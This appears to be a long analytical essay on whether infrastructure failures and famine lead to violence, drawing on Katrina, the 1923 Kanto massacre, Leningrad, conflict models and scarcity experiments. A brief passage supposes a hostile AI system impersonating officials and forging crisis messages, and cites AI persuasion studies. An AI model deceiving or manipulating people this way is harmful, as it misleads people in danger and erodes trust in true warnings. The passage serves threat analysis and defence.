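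On 2 September, David Warren, an officer guarding a police office at a strip mall in the Algiers district, shot 31-year-old Henry Glover from a second-floor lookout. William Tanner, a passing driver, took Glover in his car to a school the police were using as a base. According to evidence the U.S. Department of Justice presented at trial, officers there handcuffed Tanner and the men with him and left Glover to die in the back seat. Another officer, Greg McRae, then drove the car to a levee and burned it with Glover's body inside.

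Local and state police apparently never seriously investigated Glover's death. Federal agents opened a case in 2009, after ProPublica published a reporter's account of it. A jury convicted Warren in 2010, and he received more than 25 years in prison. An appeal court then ordered a separate trial, and a second jury acquitted him in 2013. He testified that he had thought Glover was an armed looter. McRae received 17 years for burning the body.

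### The vigilantes of Algiers Point

Algiers Point, a mostly white neighbourhood, came through the storm in fairly good condition. As many as 30 residents formed an armed group, according to Facing South's *If it moved, you shot it* (2008). They put up barricades and patrolled the streets, which black residents of other districts were using to reach an evacuation point.

The reporter A. C. Thompson spent 18 months on the case and interviewed some of the gunmen. He concluded that at least eleven people had been shot, all of them black men, and that the shooters all appeared to be white (Type Investigations, 2009). One vigilante claimed that police had told residents to do what they had to do to anyone breaking in, and to leave the bodies by the road. The count is Thompson's, and courts have tested only a small part of it.

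Prosecutors did secure a conviction for the shotgun attack of 1 September, in which Roland Bourgeois wounded three men who were walking towards a makeshift Coast Guard evacuation centre. A grand jury indicted him in 2010, but questions about his health delayed the case for years. He pleaded guilty in 2018, was sentenced to ten years in prison in February 2019 and died in custody a few days later. According to the Associated Press (2019), his sentencing ended the last prominent case from the violence after the storm.

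None of this looks like a fight over scarce food. The men of Algiers Point still had their houses. Bourgeois had said he would defend the neighbourhood from outsiders, but the outsiders he shot were trying to leave. The vigilantes had guns, barricades and a common enemy within three days, though no shortage had forced them to organise. In a longer failure, such a group might come to control who and what passed through its streets.

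### What people took

Some residents took food, water, nappies and dry clothes from abandoned shops because they had no other way to get them. Others took televisions, jewellery and guns. A firefighter told The Washington Post that he had no problem with anyone looking for food and water, but objected to people taking things they didn't need to survive.

Nobody counted either kind at the time. Tierney and colleagues say there was no solid evidence on how common looting was, who did it, or how much of what was taken would have been ruined anyway. They add that newspapers described black residents as "looting" goods and white residents as "finding" them, so press reports are a poor substitute for a count. Disaster researchers who later studied the looting found it was concentrated downtown and mostly affected businesses. They also heard more accounts of people taking necessities in the first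 week, and found that looting rose again when the city reopened.

Burglary records are the closest thing to a measurement of theft after the storm. The criminologists Kelly Frailing and Dee Wood Harper compared the months before and after Katrina and found that the burglary rate rose steeply, whereas reported burglaries in the city fell after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. But calculating a rate requires knowing the population, and in September 2005 most residents had left New Orleans and nobody knew exactly how many remained. Police were recording few crimes, which would make the figure too low, while owners who came home weeks later may have blamed burglars for things the water had carried off, which would make it too high. Burglary records also don't distinguish stealing a television from taking baby formula for a hungry child. The rise is good evidence that disasters don't always reduce theft,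 but it is a poor guide to how much theft there was.

### Elite panic

The sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess coined the term "elite panic" for how they thought officials often behave in a disaster. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), they propose three ways elites can be connected to panic. Elites may fear that the public will panic, cause the public to panic, or panic themselves. Many of their examples come from their own research on the anthrax letters of 2001, and they call the argument "evocative, not definitive".

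Here elite panic means officials' fear of disorder among the public, and the harmful measures it leads them to take. Tierney's version is more specific and has five elements, listed in the encyclopedia entry *Elite panic*: fear of social disorder, fear of the poor and of minorities and immigrants, an obsession with looting, readiness to use deadly force, and acting on rumour. All five were present in New Orleans. The writer Rebecca Solnit brought the idea to a wider audience in her book *A Paradise Built in Hell*. In an interview excerpted in Schneier's *Elite Panic* (2013), she says that elites tend to believe ordinary people are selfish and monstrous, and that disaster sociologists gained great confidence in human nature from their research.

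The idea is a good explanation for the order to leave rescue work. Nagin and Compass believed terrible things about people in the shelters, said so on television and acted on those beliefs. It explains other events less well. Evacuees passed on many of the false reports, so fear was not confined to people in power. The vigilantes were homeowners and Warren was an ordinary patrolman, so "elite" does not describe them well. Wen (2025) argues that the official panic gave white vigilantes cover, which is more plausible than calling them elites.

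Some of the fear was also reasonable. Looters had taken guns from shops, and officials said one had shot and critically wounded a police officer. The mayor could reasonably have moved some officers to deal with that. The more serious mistake was to abandon search and rescue because of stories nobody had checked.

Tierney and colleagues also argue that the coverage strengthened the case for giving the military a larger role in disasters. They call their analysis preliminary and support it with selected quotations. It is therefore stronger evidence that leading newspapers ran such stories than of how officials or readers would have behaved without them.

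### Could the violence have gone uncounted?

The obvious objection is that New Orleans had little recorded crime because the systems for recording it had broken down. Emergency telephone operators left their building as the water rose, police stations flooded, courts closed, and witnesses left for Texas. Robberies, assaults and rapes could easily have gone unrecorded.

Murders are less likely to go unrecorded, because they leave bodies. The most careful early count, *Hurricane Katrina Deaths, Louisiana, 2005* (Brunkard, Namulanda and Ratard, 2008), combined death certificates with the records of the federal mortuary team and found 971 deaths in the state. Drowning killed 387 people and heart disease 107, while only two deaths were listed as homicides and four as accidental shootings. About half of the dead were 75 or older.

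However, their tables have no information on how the injury happened for 226 of the 246 deaths attributed to injury. A sceptic could argue that many of these were murders. A coroner might also have certified a shooting without mentioning the hurricane, in which case the death might never have been counted.

Markwell and Ratard's *Deaths Directly Caused by Hurricane Katrina* added 717 autopsy reports. Its count of deaths in Louisiana was higher, at 1,155, but its count of deaths from trauma was lower, at 33. Eight of those 33 were from firearms, and eleven had no established mechanism. Most of the 226 unexplained injuries were therefore probably not injuries in the ordinary sense. Disease accounted for 47 per cent of deaths and drowning for 33 per cent.

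They accept that some violent deaths may still be missing. A gunshot victim found in floodwater could have been counted as drowned, and more than a hundred deaths still had no known cause. But violence would remain a small share of the deaths unless many victims were missed. If violence caused all eight firearm deaths and all eleven unexplained trauma deaths, it accounted for 1.6 per cent of the total. Another 20 undetected murders would raise that to 3.4 per cent.

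Murders were few compared with the 387 drownings, but their low share of deaths does not mean that the city was peaceful. Jordan said four murders was typical for a week in New Orleans, but most residents had left. If a fifth of residents had stayed and all four murders had happened in the first week, the murder rate per person would have been about five times the usual rate.

Henry Glover's death is the clearest proof that the objection is partly right. The coroner left it unclassified, citing a lack of evidence, and his successor did not rule it a homicide until 2015. But the case hardly supports the stories Nagin and Compass told. Police officers had destroyed the body and written the reports, so the undercounting we can document hid a killing by an officer, not a looter. The claim of elite panic is also compatible with real crime, since it requires only that officials acted on exaggerated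 fears and did harm, as Compass admitted.

The number of people who died because of that fear is still unknown. Tierney and colleagues say that moving the police affected stranded people's chances of survival, which must be right, but they give no figure. Of the 799 deaths for which Brunkard and colleagues had a date, 650 were dated 29 August, two days before the order, and 142 were later. Coroners may have assumed the 29 August date for some bodies found later. *More Lessons From Hurricane Katrina*, in Government Technology, reports another analysis that found 106 deaths in shelters and hospitals in the flooded area, from causes including lack of medical care, stress and violence. Prompt rescue might have saved some of those people, but others would have died because of failed generators and flooded wards whatever the police did.

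Fear of looters may also have killed people before any official gave an order. Brunkard and colleagues found that 115 people aged 75 or over drowned at home, and suggest that some older residents may have ignored the evacuation because they feared looting. Previous false alarms and poor health could also explain many of those decisions. But if even one in ten of the 115 stayed to guard their homes, that is 11 or 12 deaths, more than the eight attributed to guns in the autopsies.

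## Do rumours and lost communications cause violence?

In New Orleans, false rumours mostly delayed rescue. After the Great Kantō earthquake of 1923, false rumours led people in and around Tokyo and Yokohama to murder hundreds, and probably thousands, of Koreans. The earthquake had also cut most communications, so the massacre is an obvious case to study for anyone who expects lost communications to cause violence.

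The earthquake struck just before noon on 1 September, and about 105,000 people died or went missing. Nakamori writes in *Information and Rumors in the Great Kanto Earthquake disaster* that it badly damaged the telegraph and telephone networks, that newspapers struggled to gather or print news, and that Japan had no regular radio broadcasts yet. People told each other that Mount Fuji had erupted, that the whole region was under water and that leading politicians had died. They also said Koreans were robbing people, starting fires and poisoning wells.

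Japan ruled Korea as a colony at the time, and many Koreans had moved to Japanese cities for work. Newspapers had spent years running sensational stories about Korean plots (Hasegawa, *The 8 p.m. Battle Cry*, 2022), so their readers already feared Koreans. The killings began on the first night. Residents, army reservists and members of youth associations formed vigilante groups and hunted for Koreans. There were 562 of these groups in the capital by 16 September, according to a police study described in *Lessons from the Great Kantō Earthquake* (2023). In Fukuda, a village outside Tokyo, people killed nine Japanese, including women and children, because they suspected them of being Korean.

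The rumours had almost no basis. The governor of Kanagawa, the prefecture that includes Yokohama, compiled a report on crimes by and against Koreans after the earthquake, which the researcher Gotō Amane has recently analysed. According to Segye Ilbo's *간토대지진 조선인 학살 알고도 은폐?*, the report lists 14 crimes attributed to Koreans but describes only four clearly, all thefts, and mentions no riot or organised attack. It also lists 80 incidents in which crowds mistook Koreans for criminals, killing 170 and injuring 14. Police made arrests in three of these incidents.

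### What the police and army did

Historians have long disagreed about whether officials or ordinary people started the rumours, but Hasegawa notes that both sides agree officials played a central part in spreading them. On the afternoon of 2 September the Tokyo police decided to run what their history calls a "grand propaganda operation" to calm the public. Warnings of planned Korean attacks went out through police and military channels. That evening a police officer told evacuees outside the Imperial Palace that Koreans would attack at eight o'clock, and a group of men told the crowd to shout a battle cry when the attackers came. The crowd shouted at about eight. A policeman then arrived, called the rumours baseless and threatened to arrest anyone who shouted again.

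Hasegawa thinks officials staged this commotion to turn people against Koreans before they could riot against the government. He has some good evidence, including a police commissioner who later praised his "propaganda forces" and said they had helped prevent riots. *Coming to Terms with a Colonial Panic Attack* treats the killings more as an outbreak of colonial fear. Some officials were certainly afraid. A naval officer at the Funabashi wireless station believed Korean troops were advancing on him and sent SOS messages asking for reinforcements. Hasegawa accepts that the same person could be both panicked and opportunistic. If he is right about the staging, the term "elite panic" understates the officials' responsibility.

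Soldiers also killed people directly. The army listed 53 Koreans killed in 11 incidents and described the killings as unavoidable acts of duty. Official records are less reliable on what the police did. In Tanashi, west of central Tokyo, the police reported that they had protected Koreans and restrained the vigilantes. But elderly residents interviewed in 1957 remembered the police chief telling men to kill any Korean they found, according to OhmyNews' *조선인을 보면 죽이라* (2026).

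Nobody knows how many Koreans died. OhmyNews' *간토학살 진실 밝히려 애쓴 일본인들에게 낯을 들 수 없다* (2026) gives three figures from the time: 6,661 from a newspaper of the Korean government in exile, 2,613 from the political scientist Yoshino Sakuzō, and 233 from Japan's Justice Ministry. The first two figures draw on the same inquiry by Koreans living in Japan. Japan's Cabinet Office notes that these investigators had to work without official help and that the authorities banned Yoshino's article. The investigators could have missed victims or counted some twice. But the ministry's figure is hard to believe, because the 170 deaths in Kanagawa would leave only 63 for Tokyo and all the other prefectures. A South Korean law creating a commission to investigate the killings takes effect on 31 December 2026.

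### Why rumours spread, and when they kill

In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed that the amount of rumour varies with the importance of the subject multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence, so there should be no rumour if either is zero. People don't gossip about a lost umbrella in another city, because it doesn't matter to them, or about whether the building in front of them is on fire, because they can see for themselves. Allport and Postman's rule is more of a rough guide than a measured law, and later researchers found that anxiety often predicted rumour better than importance did.

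In *Improvised News* (1966), the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani saw rumour as a way for people to work out what is happening when they need to act and can't get enough news from their usual sources. They put together the best account they can from what others tell them. Much of that account may be right. People do this when they ask strangers in a queue where to find clean water or whether the wells are safe.

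A long infrastructure failure would raise both of Allport and Postman's terms, since nearly everything would matter and hardly anyone could check anything. So we should expect a lot of rumours, but not necessarily a lot of killing. In 1923 the story about Mount Fuji spread during the same loss of communications as the story about the wells, but it gave nobody a reason to kill a neighbour. The deadly rumours named a group that many Japanese already distrusted, and officials repeated those rumours.

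North-west Saitama, inland from Tokyo, had no recorded earthquake damage, but many Koreans were killed there too. The killers had not lost their homes, so hardship can't be the main explanation. In *Record of the 1923 Kanto Earthquake in the Northwest of Saitama Prefecture*, Shinoda and Arai report that refugees from Tokyo brought the story about the wells and that a newspaper printed an article about the rumours. In *Confusion of the people in the northwestern area of Saitama Prefecture*, Shinoda reports that the inscription on a memorial stone in the town of Kumagaya attributes the killings to the loss of transport and communications, which left people unable to check what they heard.

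The stone's explanation, that silence made things worse, is probably right, but it also suited the authorities. When Japanese police and army analysts studied the massacre in the early 1960s, they blamed misinformation and the lack of reliable news, and maintained that their predecessors had done all they could. They also predicted that vigilantes would return after Tokyo's next great earthquake. Bousai Plus, a Japanese disaster-preparedness newsletter, quotes a government panel's finding that no other natural disaster in Japan's history is known to have set off killing on this scale. Other Japanese earthquakes have also cut communications, so lost communications can't be enough on their own to cause it.

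I doubt that radio would have prevented the massacre if it had arrived a couple of years earlier, as some people argue it would have. It would have helped if the broadcasters had known the truth and wanted to tell it. Nakamori points out that some wireless stations, ships, and police and railway lines still worked after the earthquake. The naval officer sent his SOS messages about a nonexistent Korean force from one of those stations, Funabashi.

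### How fear alone can start a fight

The vigilantes of 1923 attacked people who were no threat to them. Violence can also start between two armed groups that would both prefer peace, because neither can be sure of the other's intentions. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar may want only to leave, but each man may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing.

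In an invented example, two groups live on opposite sides of a river, each with some food. If both hold back, each gets 10 points. If one attacks while the other holds back, the attacker gets 8 and the victim gets 2, because fighting destroys some of the food and kills some of the attackers. If both attack, each gets 4. Neither group gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour, since it would get 8 points instead of 10.

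Suppose one group thinks the other will attack with probability *p*. Its average payoff is 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 10 − 8*p* if it holds back and 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p* = 8 − 4*p* if it attacks. Holding back is better only when *p* is below 50 per cent.

If food becomes scarce and a successful raid is worth 9.5 instead of 8, peace is still the best result for everyone. But attacking is now worth 9.5 − 5.5*p*, so holding back is better only while *p* is below 20 per cent.

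| Feared chance of attack | Holding back | Attacking, before scarcity | Attacking, after scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 7.6 | 8.95 |
| 30% | 7.6 | 6.8 | 7.85 |
| 60% | 5.2 | 5.6 | 6.2 |

A group that puts the danger at 30 per cent would keep the peace in the first case and attack in the second, even though it is no more suspicious or aggressive than before. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel's *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2010) separates predatory motives (the gain from attacking someone peaceful) from pre-emptive ones (the gain from not being caught unprepared). The groups by the river have only pre-emptive motives. The paper also shows that more weapons don't reliably bring peace when each side judges the danger differently, because weapons increase both the harm a group risks by starting a fight and the harm it suffers if it is hit first.

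Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) that a small chance of meeting a truly aggressive opponent can make others aggressive out of fear. Suppose that ten groups in every hundred are robbers who will attack whatever happens, and another fifteen will attack if they put the danger above 5 per cent. The robbers alone exceed that limit, so 25 groups in a hundred attack. The other 75 would have tolerated that level of danger before food became scarce, but scarcity has lowered their limit to 20 per cent, so they attack too. Baliga and Sjöström also found that talking can help a great deal, even when nobody can enforce a promise, so two groups that meet every morning have a remedy they would lack if they only heard about each other.

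The example leaves out that real groups can post guards, move away or hide their food. Neighbours who expect to deal with each other for years also have more to lose from a raid than the 2 points in the example. Most people in a blackout know the families next door well enough to think the danger from them is near zero. I therefore expect this kind of fighting mainly between strangers, such as a town's residents and people walking towards the town, and mainly after hunger has made raids more valuable.

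### Do working phones reduce violence?

In *Technology and Collective Action* (2013), Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and found that organised violence was more likely in squares with mobile phone coverage. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a lack of communication caused violence. The two researchers argue that phones help rebels recruit, plan and keep members in line. But phones also help journalists hear about attacks, and Nils Weidmann later argued that better reporting explains at least part of such results.

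Jacob Shapiro and Weidmann reported in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015) that insurgent attacks in Iraq fell after mobile coverage expanded. Residents could inform on insurgents safely from home, and the security forces could listen in on calls. The two results are compatible if phones help whichever side has more use for them. Iraq had a large army that could act on tips. If a village's police have stopped working, residents might know who robbed the grain store but have nobody to report it to.

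In *Pulling the Plug* (2015), Anita Gohdes compared daily records of killings by the Syrian government with the dates of national internet shutdowns and found that government forces killed more people during the shutdowns. She also tested whether the shutdowns had only changed how many deaths went unrecorded, and found no sign that they had. But the Syrian government appears to have cut the network as part of its military offensives, so her study is good evidence that an armed force may cut communications before attacking civilians, not that civilians attack each other when the internet goes down.

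None of these three studies covers a region that lost phones, power and news together, and their findings conflict even on the direction of the effect. Losing communications would make it harder to call for help, but also harder for a gang to coordinate a raid. An estimate of deaths shouldn't include extra deaths from violence simply because phones have stopped working.

### Messages from an enemy

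*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) models an extremist third party who sends public messages to two sides. When each side's fear increases the other's, a hawkish extremist who wants them to fight can set off a conflict by making both more aggressive. If a broadcast raises each river group's estimate of the danger from 10 to 25 per cent, peace fails after scarcity. It matters that the broadcast is public, because each group also knows that the other has heard it.

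Recent AI systems are good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, an AI system got people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did.

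The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt lied to was almost unrelated to the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that factual detail was a main source of persuasion in earlier experiments, while studies disagree on how much it helps to tailor messages to the individual.

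These results transfer poorly to a city without power. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, with willing participants who had working devices. Hackenburg and colleagues stress that a persuasive system still has to reach people, and infrastructure failure would cut off most of its audience. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in people surveyed again five to ten months later, although a rumour that lasts only one night can still lead to a killing. The results also concern people's views on policy, not their willingness to commit violence.

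The ability to impersonate officials may be more dangerous than eloquence. The warning outside the Imperial Palace was crude, but it worked because a policeman delivered it. A hostile AI system that could imitate a governor or police commander on the few channels still working would have the same advantage, and would need to convince only the people who command armed men. It could also do harm without mentioning violence, for example by telling drivers that a safe road was closed. Once people had caught one forgery, they might stop believing true messages too, including those about where to find food.

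### Would a shortwave network help?

Denkenberger and colleagues propose a backup radio network of ten large stations that can transmit across oceans and 4,000 smaller receivers, all with their own power. Each receiver would connect to a laptop and a printer. They estimate that the network would cost about $5 million and that 80 per cent of the world's people would live within about 40 kilometres of a receiver, or a day's travel without a motor vehicle. The messages would reassure people and explain how to make water safe, keep warm and build simple farm tools.

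This plan costs very little for what it might do, and it addresses the right problem, since Shibutani's account implies that people improvise less when they have real news. But coverage would be sparse, because four thousand receivers for 80 per cent of humanity is one for about 1.6 million people. Most people would hear the printed message third-hand, and it could change on the way as any rumour does. The small receivers also could not transmit, so a town that heard bandits were coming could not ask whether it was true. Denkenberger and colleagues would add two-way links for many cities in the following months. They also note that up to 1.5 million amateur radio stations might be able to use shortwave, and some of those operators could answer questions much sooner.

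If the network faced a hostile AI system, it would also need a way to prove who sent each message, because a receiver would print forged messages as well as real ones. Operators could check a digital signature without an internet connection if they had stored the right key beforehand and their laptop had not been compromised. Printed code sheets would be slower but would not depend on the laptop. Either method would have to be in place before the failure, and would show only that a message came from the government, not that it was true. In Tokyo in 1923, when the government sent out false warnings, such proof would have made them more convincing.

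## How does behaviour change when hunger lasts for months?

Hunger takes weeks or months to change how people behave. In *Social Responses During Severe Food Shortages and Famine* (1980), the anthropologist Robert Dirks compared other researchers' accounts of famines in many societies. He proposed that communities pass through three phases: alarm, resistance and exhaustion. He took the names from the physiologist Hans Selye, who had used them for the body's response to prolonged stress.

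Thomas, Paine and Brenton describe the phases in a later review that combines Dirks's work with a similar survey by Charles Laughlin and Ivan Brady. During the alarm phase, people become busier and more sociable. They share more than usual and seek out distant contacts who might help, and some family members leave to find work. They also expect their leaders to act. Most riots and rebellions happen in this phase, while people still have the strength for them.

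During resistance, people save their energy and share with fewer others. Families hide their food and tell the neighbours they have run out. They keep helping close relatives but stop sharing with the poor, the old and the chronically ill. Theft and violence increase, and people guard their possessions more closely.

Once people are exhausted, even families may stop cooperating. Some parents abandon or sell their children, some families drive out elderly relatives, and people hide food from others in the same house. Most people move as little as possible. Leaders matter less because they have nothing left to hand out, though gangs of young people may still forage or rob together. Some sharing usually continues.

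Dirks's phases are a useful description, but he was fitting famine accounts into an existing scheme. Most of the accounts came from poor farming and herding societies, and the phases have no fixed length. Thomas and colleagues warn against generalising too much about how people respond, because groups enter a food shortage with different resources and expectations. Households differ in the same way, so in a city without deliveries one family could have enough food to share while the family next door was already starving.

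### What families give up first

In 1988 Jane Corbett compared studies of how households in Africa and Asia responded to food shortages, and found that they took steps in a fairly regular order. Families first ate less, gathered wild foods, borrowed from relatives, sold small animals and sent somebody away to work. Later they sold things they needed to earn a living, such as oxen, tools and land. When they had nothing more to sell, they left home on foot.

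The order makes sense because the early steps are easier to reverse. A family can buy another goat after a good harvest, but may never get back a field it has sold. Alex de Waal found that people in Darfur, Sudan, chose to go hungry during the famine of 1984–85 to keep their livelihoods. This is evidence against the idea that hunger quickly makes people care only about the next meal.

Selling possessions gets a family food only if somebody else has food and wants what they are selling. Michael Watts, whose research Thomas and colleagues summarise, found that poor Hausa farmers in northern Nigeria sold animals and land cheaply to richer neighbours, who also lent them grain at very high interest. In a regional infrastructure failure, a family in a flat might have a car and a television but find nobody willing to trade flour for them. City residents could therefore resort to leaving or stealing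 sooner than farmers do.

In *Man and Society in Calamity*, the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin argued that disasters push people towards opposite extremes, making some more brutal and others more generous or devout. He had joined an expedition to study mass starvation in Russia's Volga region in 1921, according to *«I'VE SEEN FAMINE END NOW I KNOW WHAT IT IS»* (Vasilenko, 2021). He thought that fewer than one per cent of starving people turned to cannibalism in societies that normally forbid it, and that fewer than one per cent killed relatives or friends.

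Those percentages were his judgement, not counts. But his account describes how people differed from one another, while Dirks's describes only how a whole community changes. In Dirks's account, a fall in sharing by half could mean that everyone gives half as much or that half the people give nothing.

### What hunger does to the body and mood

The best-known experiment on long-term hunger began at the University of Minnesota in 1944, when the Allies expected to find many starving people as they liberated Europe. The volunteers were 36 healthy men, all conscientious objectors. For the first 12 weeks they ate normally, at about 3,200 kilocalories a day, according to *Requirements for essential micronutrients during caloric restriction and fasting*. For the next 24 weeks they ate mostly potatoes, cabbage and grains, walked about five kilometres a day and lost about a quarter of their body weight.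 *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding* puts their intake during this period at 1,600 to 1,800 kilocalories a day.

*Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* reports that the men became restless, irritable and impulsive, and that some reported violent urges. By the end, all of them walked unsteadily and none could do hard physical work. *Might Starvation-Induced Adaptations in Muscle Mass, Muscle Morphology and Muscle Function Contribute*, a review of research related to anorexia, describes them as indecisive and reluctant to make plans or join in social activities. Their depression scores rose sharply and returned to normal once they had regained weight.

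The experiment is good evidence that hunger by itself can change someone's mood and energy, because the men were not also fleeing an army or burying relatives. But it is poor evidence about how much violence to expect, because the volunteers were pacifists who had doctors, knew when the hunger would end, and had no starving children to feed. Their hunger was also fairly mild compared with that of some prisoners in Nazi camps, who had lived for years on 400 to 800 kilocalories a day or less.

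### Why starving people seldom keep fighting

A starving man may hit somebody in a bread queue, but would find it much harder to stay in an armed group for three months. He would have to walk long distances, stay awake on guard and plan for next week, and the Minnesota volunteers lost much of their ability to do these things. He would also have to trust the others to share what they took, and Dirks's resistance phase involves a loss of trust.

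The main obstacles to a raid are having the strength to set out and the risk of coming back with nothing, which may leave the raiders too weak to try again. The energy a raid uses is easier to replace. Suppose that twenty men each walk 40 kilometres and burn about 2,400 kilocalories. Together they use 48,000 kilocalories, which they could replace with about 14 kilograms of flour, less than one large sack.

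Groups that raid successfully stop starving. The people who keep fighting during a famine are mostly those who still eat, such as soldiers or gangs that take other people's food. Starving people are less likely to revolt because they are exhausted, but their exhaustion also makes their remaining food easier to steal. An estimate of deaths should not assume that violence ends once most people are too weak to commit it.

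### The siege of Leningrad

German and Finnish forces cut off Leningrad, now St Petersburg, on 8 September 1941, with about 2.5 million civilians inside. That winter the city lost its electricity, water, heating and sewerage. The siege is probably the closest historical match for a long infrastructure failure in a large modern city, except that the government kept working.

The authorities rationed bread by category. From 20 November to 25 December, manual workers received 250 grams a day, while office workers, dependants and children received 125 grams. The smaller ration was a few slices, bulked out with cellulose, and provided perhaps 300 kilocalories. Other foods were also rationed, but shops often had none.

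| Month | Workers' daily bread at month's end | Dependants' daily bread at month's end | Registered deaths in the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1941 | 250 g | 125 g | about 11,000 |
| December 1941 | 350 g | 200 g | about 53,000 |
| January 1942 | 400 g | 250 g | about 97,000 |
| February 1942 | 500 g | 300 g | about 96,000 |

Soviet records were incomplete, so these death counts are minimums. The first people starved to death in late October, and by January and February the death rate was thirty times its peacetime level, according to the historian Sergey Yarov's book on the siege. Deaths kept rising after the authorities increased the ration, because people had already lost so much weight, the winter was very cold and the bread did not always arrive.

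Someone who lost a ration card could starve before the next month's cards came out. Andrews, writing about the siege for History.com, says theft and murder for cards became a constant threat. Police reportedly recorded 1,216 such murders in the first half of 1942. In a population of around two million, that would be about 120 per 100,000 a year, which is very high for any city. But more than 400,000 people died in those six months, so the murders were about 0.3 per cent of deaths. That percentage leaves out people who starved because someone stole their card.

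Police made their first arrests for cannibalism in November. Andrews puts the eventual total at more than 2,000, while DW's *Leningrad* gives a range of 1,000 to 2,000 cases. Even 2,000 would be fewer than one in a thousand of the people trapped in the city, although police must have missed some. Most of those arrested had eaten people who were already dead. The writer Daniil Granin, who survived the siege, told the German parliament about a mother who kept her daughter alive with the flesh of her dead three-year-old, so even cannibalism was not always a sign that families had abandoned each other.

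Throughout the worst months, bakeries kept making bread, officials issued ration cards and the police made arrests. Lorries brought food across frozen Lake Ladoga, and the authorities evacuated about 500,000 people by that route in early 1942. In the spring, residents who could still work cleared months of filth and many bodies from the streets, and trams began running again in April. Crowds sometimes attacked bread shops, but there was no general uprising.

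People had several reasons to keep order. Many hated the besieging army, and the secret police punished dissent. Residents also depended on rations, so anyone who wrecked a bread shop risked losing the next day's bread. We can't tell from one city how much each reason mattered. If a regional failure also stopped the government from distributing food, people would no longer have rations to protect by keeping order.

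Order also did not prevent most of the deaths. Bidlack and Lomagin (2012), who worked largely from formerly secret Soviet documents, put the toll at close to one million. An estimate that assumes cooperation can therefore still be very high if there is too little food to share.

### Did hunger make the Ik selfish?

The most famous account of a community that stopped cooperating is *The Mountain People* (1972), by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull. He lived among the Ik, a small group in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda, in the mid-1960s. He described them abandoning children and called them "the loveless people". He believed scarcity had given them a culture of selfishness, and he wanted the government to round them up and scatter them in groups of about ten so that the culture would die out.

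The linguist Bernd Heine visited the Ik in 1983 and found them so unlike Turnbull's account that he sometimes thought he was among a different people. *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which 120 adults each received about a day's wage and chose how much to give to an anonymous member of their community. In the basic version, players gave away 23 per cent on average. The average across 17 comparable studies of other societies was 35 per cent, but those studies varied so much that anything from 19 to 52 per cent would have been unsurprising.

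Players gave more when the researchers both described the recipient as needy and asked about local spirits that many Ik believe punish selfish people. Townsend also saw households sharing food every day. The Ik told her they shared more during the dry months, when their stores run low. This fits Dirks's account of the alarm phase.

This is strong evidence against a permanently selfish culture, even though the researchers recruited whoever was in the village. But Turnbull was there during a severe famine in 1965 and 1966, and Townsend and colleagues accept that his observations of selfishness may have been accurate. They follow Dirks in arguing that starving people had become physically unable to cooperate.

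Nobody measured the Ik's strength or sharing week by week in 1966, so that explanation remains a plausible guess. Dirks had also used the Ik as one of his cases, so his scheme and the newer account do not independently confirm each other. The Ik's generous habits returned within 50 years, and Heine's visit suggests that they may have returned much sooner.

### Experiments on scarcity and spite

Researchers can study how scarcity affects behaviour by comparing people who live with different amounts of it. In *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation*, Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2013) studied 120 livestock herders in southern Namibia. Half lived where the soil supported plenty of grazing and half where it supported very little. Both groups shared the same ethnicity, language and religion.

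Each herder received ten Namibian dollars and could spend one dollar to destroy five of an anonymous partner's, gaining nothing by it. In the area with poor grazing, 24 of 60 herders did this, compared with 14 of 60 in the better area. Among those who expected their partner to destroy their money, 93 per cent in the poor area and 69 per cent in the better area destroyed their partner's money.

The same people also decided how much money to put into a shared fund that benefited their group. Herders with poor grazing contributed 47 per cent of their money and those in the other area 45 per cent. Scarcity seems to have made people more willing to hurt each other without making them less willing to cooperate. Prediger and colleagues add that this may hold only while people have enough to survive.

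*The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews many similar experiments. In one, Syrian refugees were more likely to destroy other people's money if they lived in parts of a camp with fewer facilities, and they treated people from other districts worse than their own neighbours. In another, players could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to retaliate. Nobody did this when only one player had the option, but the rate rose to 77.8 per cent when both had it. Most of these attacks came from fear of being attacked first, as in the example of the two groups by the river.

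In a simpler version of the game, about half of the players struck first when both sides could attack. When the researchers also let them defend themselves, most of those players did that instead. A village that can guard its grain store may therefore have less reason to attack the next village.

These percentages should not go into an estimate of deaths. The players had eaten, the sums were small and nobody got hurt. Small changes to the game also have a large effect on the results. In one experiment that Jeon and Mago describe, destruction fell almost to zero when the researchers presented the money as common property. The experiments are more useful for showing that scarcity can increase spite and that much of the harm comes from fear.

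### When violence is most likely

Dirks's resistance phase probably carries the greatest risk of violence between residents. People are hungry enough to steal and strong enough to do it, and some neighbours still have food. They have also stopped sharing with most people outside the family, so someone who runs out has fewer peaceful ways to get a meal. Riots may come earlier, when crowds still think the authorities can help them.

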